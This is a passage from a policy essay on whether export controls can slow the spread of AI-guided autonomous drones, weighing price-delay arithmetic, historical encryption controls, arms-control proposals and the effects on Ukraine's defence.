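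RUSI nevertheless calls the spread of autonomous weapons inevitable, though some kinds will spread faster than others. Homemade ones are the most likely to spread, including to armed groups, but they are fragile and have little effect on a modern army unless used in large numbers. Factory-made weapons are almost as likely to spread and are more dangerous. A few countries are developing "boutique" weapons against specific targets, such as part of an enemy's nuclear deterrent. These could upset the balance of power most, but only the wealthiest states can afford them. A control that raises prices probably has the most effect on factory-made weapons, because their buyers need a seller and must stay within a budget.

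Research on agreements to limit the training of large models supports the third premise. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes two trends that make such limits harder to enforce. Better algorithms need less computing for the same dangerous ability, so governments have to keep lowering the computing threshold. Better hardware fits the same computing into smaller buildings and consumer graphics cards. As the threshold falls, finding hidden computers is the task most likely to become unmanageable. Finding the computers used to train a drone's detector is already unmanageable, because one graphics card can train the model in a working day.

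### What a tripled price buys

The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from Sytsma's model. Suppose the cost of a weapon halves every two years, and a control triples it. The controlled price is back at the original level after *t* years, when

3 × (1/2)^(*t*/2) = 1, which gives *t* = 2 × log₂ 3 ≈ 3.2 years.

If costs halve every two years, controls that triple a weapon's price delay its fall to any given level by 3.2 years, whatever the starting price. Doubling the price causes a delay of two years, and multiplying it by ten causes a delay of only 6.6 years. If costs halve every year, tripling the price causes a delay of only 1.6 years.

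The delay affects only buyers for whom the price is close to the most they would pay. Suppose the weapon costs $2,000 today. An armed group that would pay at most $1,000 can buy it in two years without the control, and in a little over five with it. An army that would pay $10,000 can buy it today, for $2,000 without the control or $6,000 with it. The control reduces the number of weapons the army can buy with a fixed budget, but does not make it wait.

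Most real controls also raise the price of only one part of a weapon. The premium that Russian buyers have paid on other controlled goods would add about $218 to the price of a Jetson kit. If the price of complete weapons halves every two years, an extra $218 would set back buyers of a $450 FPV drone by about 14 months and buyers of a $6,000 Hornet by just over five weeks.

The weakest assumption here is that the price halves at a steady rate. If the price of simple guidance modules has nearly stopped falling, a control could keep it higher for as long as the control lasts. But almost everyone who wants one of these modules can already afford it, so the control would stop very few buyers.

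### The case that nobody can stop the spread

Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, sees no clear point at which a government could intervene in drone development. Drones are simple, and their memory and computing parts come from ordinary consumer supply chains. Choussat compares large swarms with other weapons of mass destruction, but drones, unlike those weapons, also have legitimate civilian and military uses, so a drone factory is not suspect in itself. A country cut off by some governments might also get military designs from Russia or China, which have been willing to share them with their allies.

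The semiconductor sanctions on Russia failed to keep chips out of Russian weapons, and Choussat cites them as proof that such parts are too easy to get. But the sanctions appear to have made the chips more expensive, which is all that a delaying control is meant to do. Choussat also concludes that nonproliferation works only while a threat is still unrealised, which is a reason to start controls early. It is too late to control terminal guidance, which both armies in Ukraine use, but perhaps not large swarms that find their own targets.

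In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) called restrictions on AI hardware and software "futile" because the engineers are not scarce, the code is free to download, and the chips are modest. Their example is the V-Bat, an American drone that can fly in autonomous swarms with a computer matching Nvidia's Jetson Orin NX. They put the Orin NX at 1/48 of the American export threshold. Under the rule's own formula it is at about 1/12, which is still far too slow for the rule to cover.

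They did see one bottleneck, military training data, and thought it more feasible to protect data sets and trained models than to restrict research. They also worried that visa bans and limits on publication would harm AI research around the world without keeping the weapons from anyone. They wanted governments to restrict use instead, for example by never sending autonomous weapons into combat without their own soldiers on the same battlefield.

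Encryption is the usual historical example. The United States once classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts that the knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software, that industry lobbied against the rules, and that the government had largely dismantled the rules by 2000. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, argues more generally that controls on software and data have worked far less well than controls on physical goods.

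The encryption example fits a detector file very well and a drone less well. An encryption program needs only a computer its user already owns, but someone who copies a targeting model still has to obtain an airframe, motors and a warhead. Even the encryption rules had some effect on companies that sold openly. For much of the 1990s, American firms shipped web browsers with deliberately weak encryption to foreign customers.

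### The case for slowing it down

In *Is It Too Late to Stop the Spread of Autonomous Weapons?* (The National Interest, 2022), Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of drone swarms, argued that the answer depends on the weapon. He recommended that the United States give some autonomous weapons to its allies, try hard to stop the spread of others, and consider binding limits on its own development of huge anti-personnel swarms.

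Kallenborn thought design would matter a great deal. If engineers build the AI so closely into one aircraft that it is useless in another, a thief or smuggler gains little by taking the software. The market for cheap drones has instead moved towards separate guidance modules that fit many airframes. The Fourth Law's reported lock against Russian use partly makes up for this loss of protection.

Two years later Anthony De Luca-Baratta and Josh Curtis proposed stricter measures in The National Interest's *How to Slow the Spread of Lethal AI*. They wanted export controls on advanced algorithms, and sanctions on irresponsible developers even in allied countries. Under their plan, the president would forbid federally funded researchers to publish code with potential combat uses unless the Commerce Department granted a waiver. Their main target was software that lets a swarm carry out a whole attack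 by itself. They expected the measures only to delay its spread, giving the United States and its allies time to adapt.

Lamberth and Scharre (2023) thought a total ban on military AI was unworkable but that states could prohibit some uses if everyone knew what was banned and could check compliance. Inspectors might examine software, measure physical features such as a drone's size and payload, or monitor computing hardware. Only measuring physical features looks practical for cheap weapons, and it does not show whether a person or the weapon selects the target.

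American policy on small drones has since moved away from these proposals. The August 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security raised the flight-time threshold and removed national-security controls from certain specially designed drone parts. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones* notes that the rule advances the goals of a presidential order called "Unleashing American Drone Dominance". Controls on Jetsons would move policy back towards restriction, if they ever take effect.

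Diplomacy has not made up for this. In *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Hiebert describes the main military powers as losing interest and looks to middle powers to argue for responsible use. The vague mandate from Geneva in November supports that description.

The more modest case for slowing the spread has held up better. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its files, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Developers published the files for small detectors long ago, so the remaining chokepoints are unpublished combat footage, finished modules and large orders of computers. Controls on these would mostly slow down buyers who need thousands of weapons.

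### Whether controls disarm the defender

Brookings' *Applying arms control frameworks to autonomous weapons* traces opposition to arms control to the fear that an enemy will build the weapons while one's own side cannot. Ukraine's situation gives that fear a moral basis. De Luca-Baratta and Curtis report that in March 2024 Ukraine's army was firing about 2,000 artillery shells a day, roughly a fifth of the Russian rate. FPV drones helped make up the difference, and volunteers and soldiers built many of them from commercial parts. Blanchard notes in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that autonomy can also help an army short of soldiers.

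A control that raised the price of drones by half for everyone would cut the number a fixed budget can buy by a third. Both armies in a war would face the same increase, but the one with plenty of artillery shells could bear it better. The effect of controls can be even more uneven, as when China's restrictions on parts delayed deliveries to Ukraine while parts continued to reach Russian factories.

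Rules can target users instead of the technology. Western sanctions on electronics apply to Russia but not to Ukraine, and the American drone rule keeps its checks on military buyers in certain countries. This answers the objection in principle, but such rules depend on sellers knowing their customers, and governments may restrict the wrong armies.

Another reply is that rules can focus on attacks on people. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that must not be crossed", as Blanchard reports. Ukraine could accept that line and still use autonomous drones against lorries and tanks, and terminal guidance against soldiers whom a pilot has marked. But this would somewhat weaken its defence against the small groups of infantry that Russia often sends to attack on foot, because jamming can prevent a pilot from marking them. If Russia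 ignored the rule, only Ukraine would have this disadvantage.

Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how well a model can tell a soldier from a civilian or from someone who is surrendering. Until someone shows that a model can do this reliably, the case for the restriction is strong, even for a country under attack. The restriction also need not be a treaty that Russia refuses to sign. Blanchard points out that governments are also considering political commitments and guidance on existing law, although some fear that modest steps now will prevent stronger ones later.

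### Using the time

Sytsma would use the time to work on defences and on the specific inputs needed to turn an AI capability into harm, because those inputs may stay scarce after the models have become common. For armed groups that want to build drones, one such input is explosives, which most countries already require a licence to sell.

Jamming radio links doesn't stop drones that don't use them, so armies have to block these drones with nets or shoot them down. In November 2025 NATO held a live-fire demonstration in Poland of Merops, an anti-drone system that uses AI and launches small interceptors. Interceptors that steer themselves to a drone also need onboard computers, so a broad control on edge computers would slow down defence as well as attack.

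Building such defences around cities and power stations takes years. If it took five, and the price of attack drones halved every two years, a control would have to multiply that price by about 5.7 to keep the drones as expensive as they are today until the defences were ready. Sanctions on Russia have less than doubled the average price of controlled goods from China. Governments would therefore need to start work on the defences no later than on the controls.
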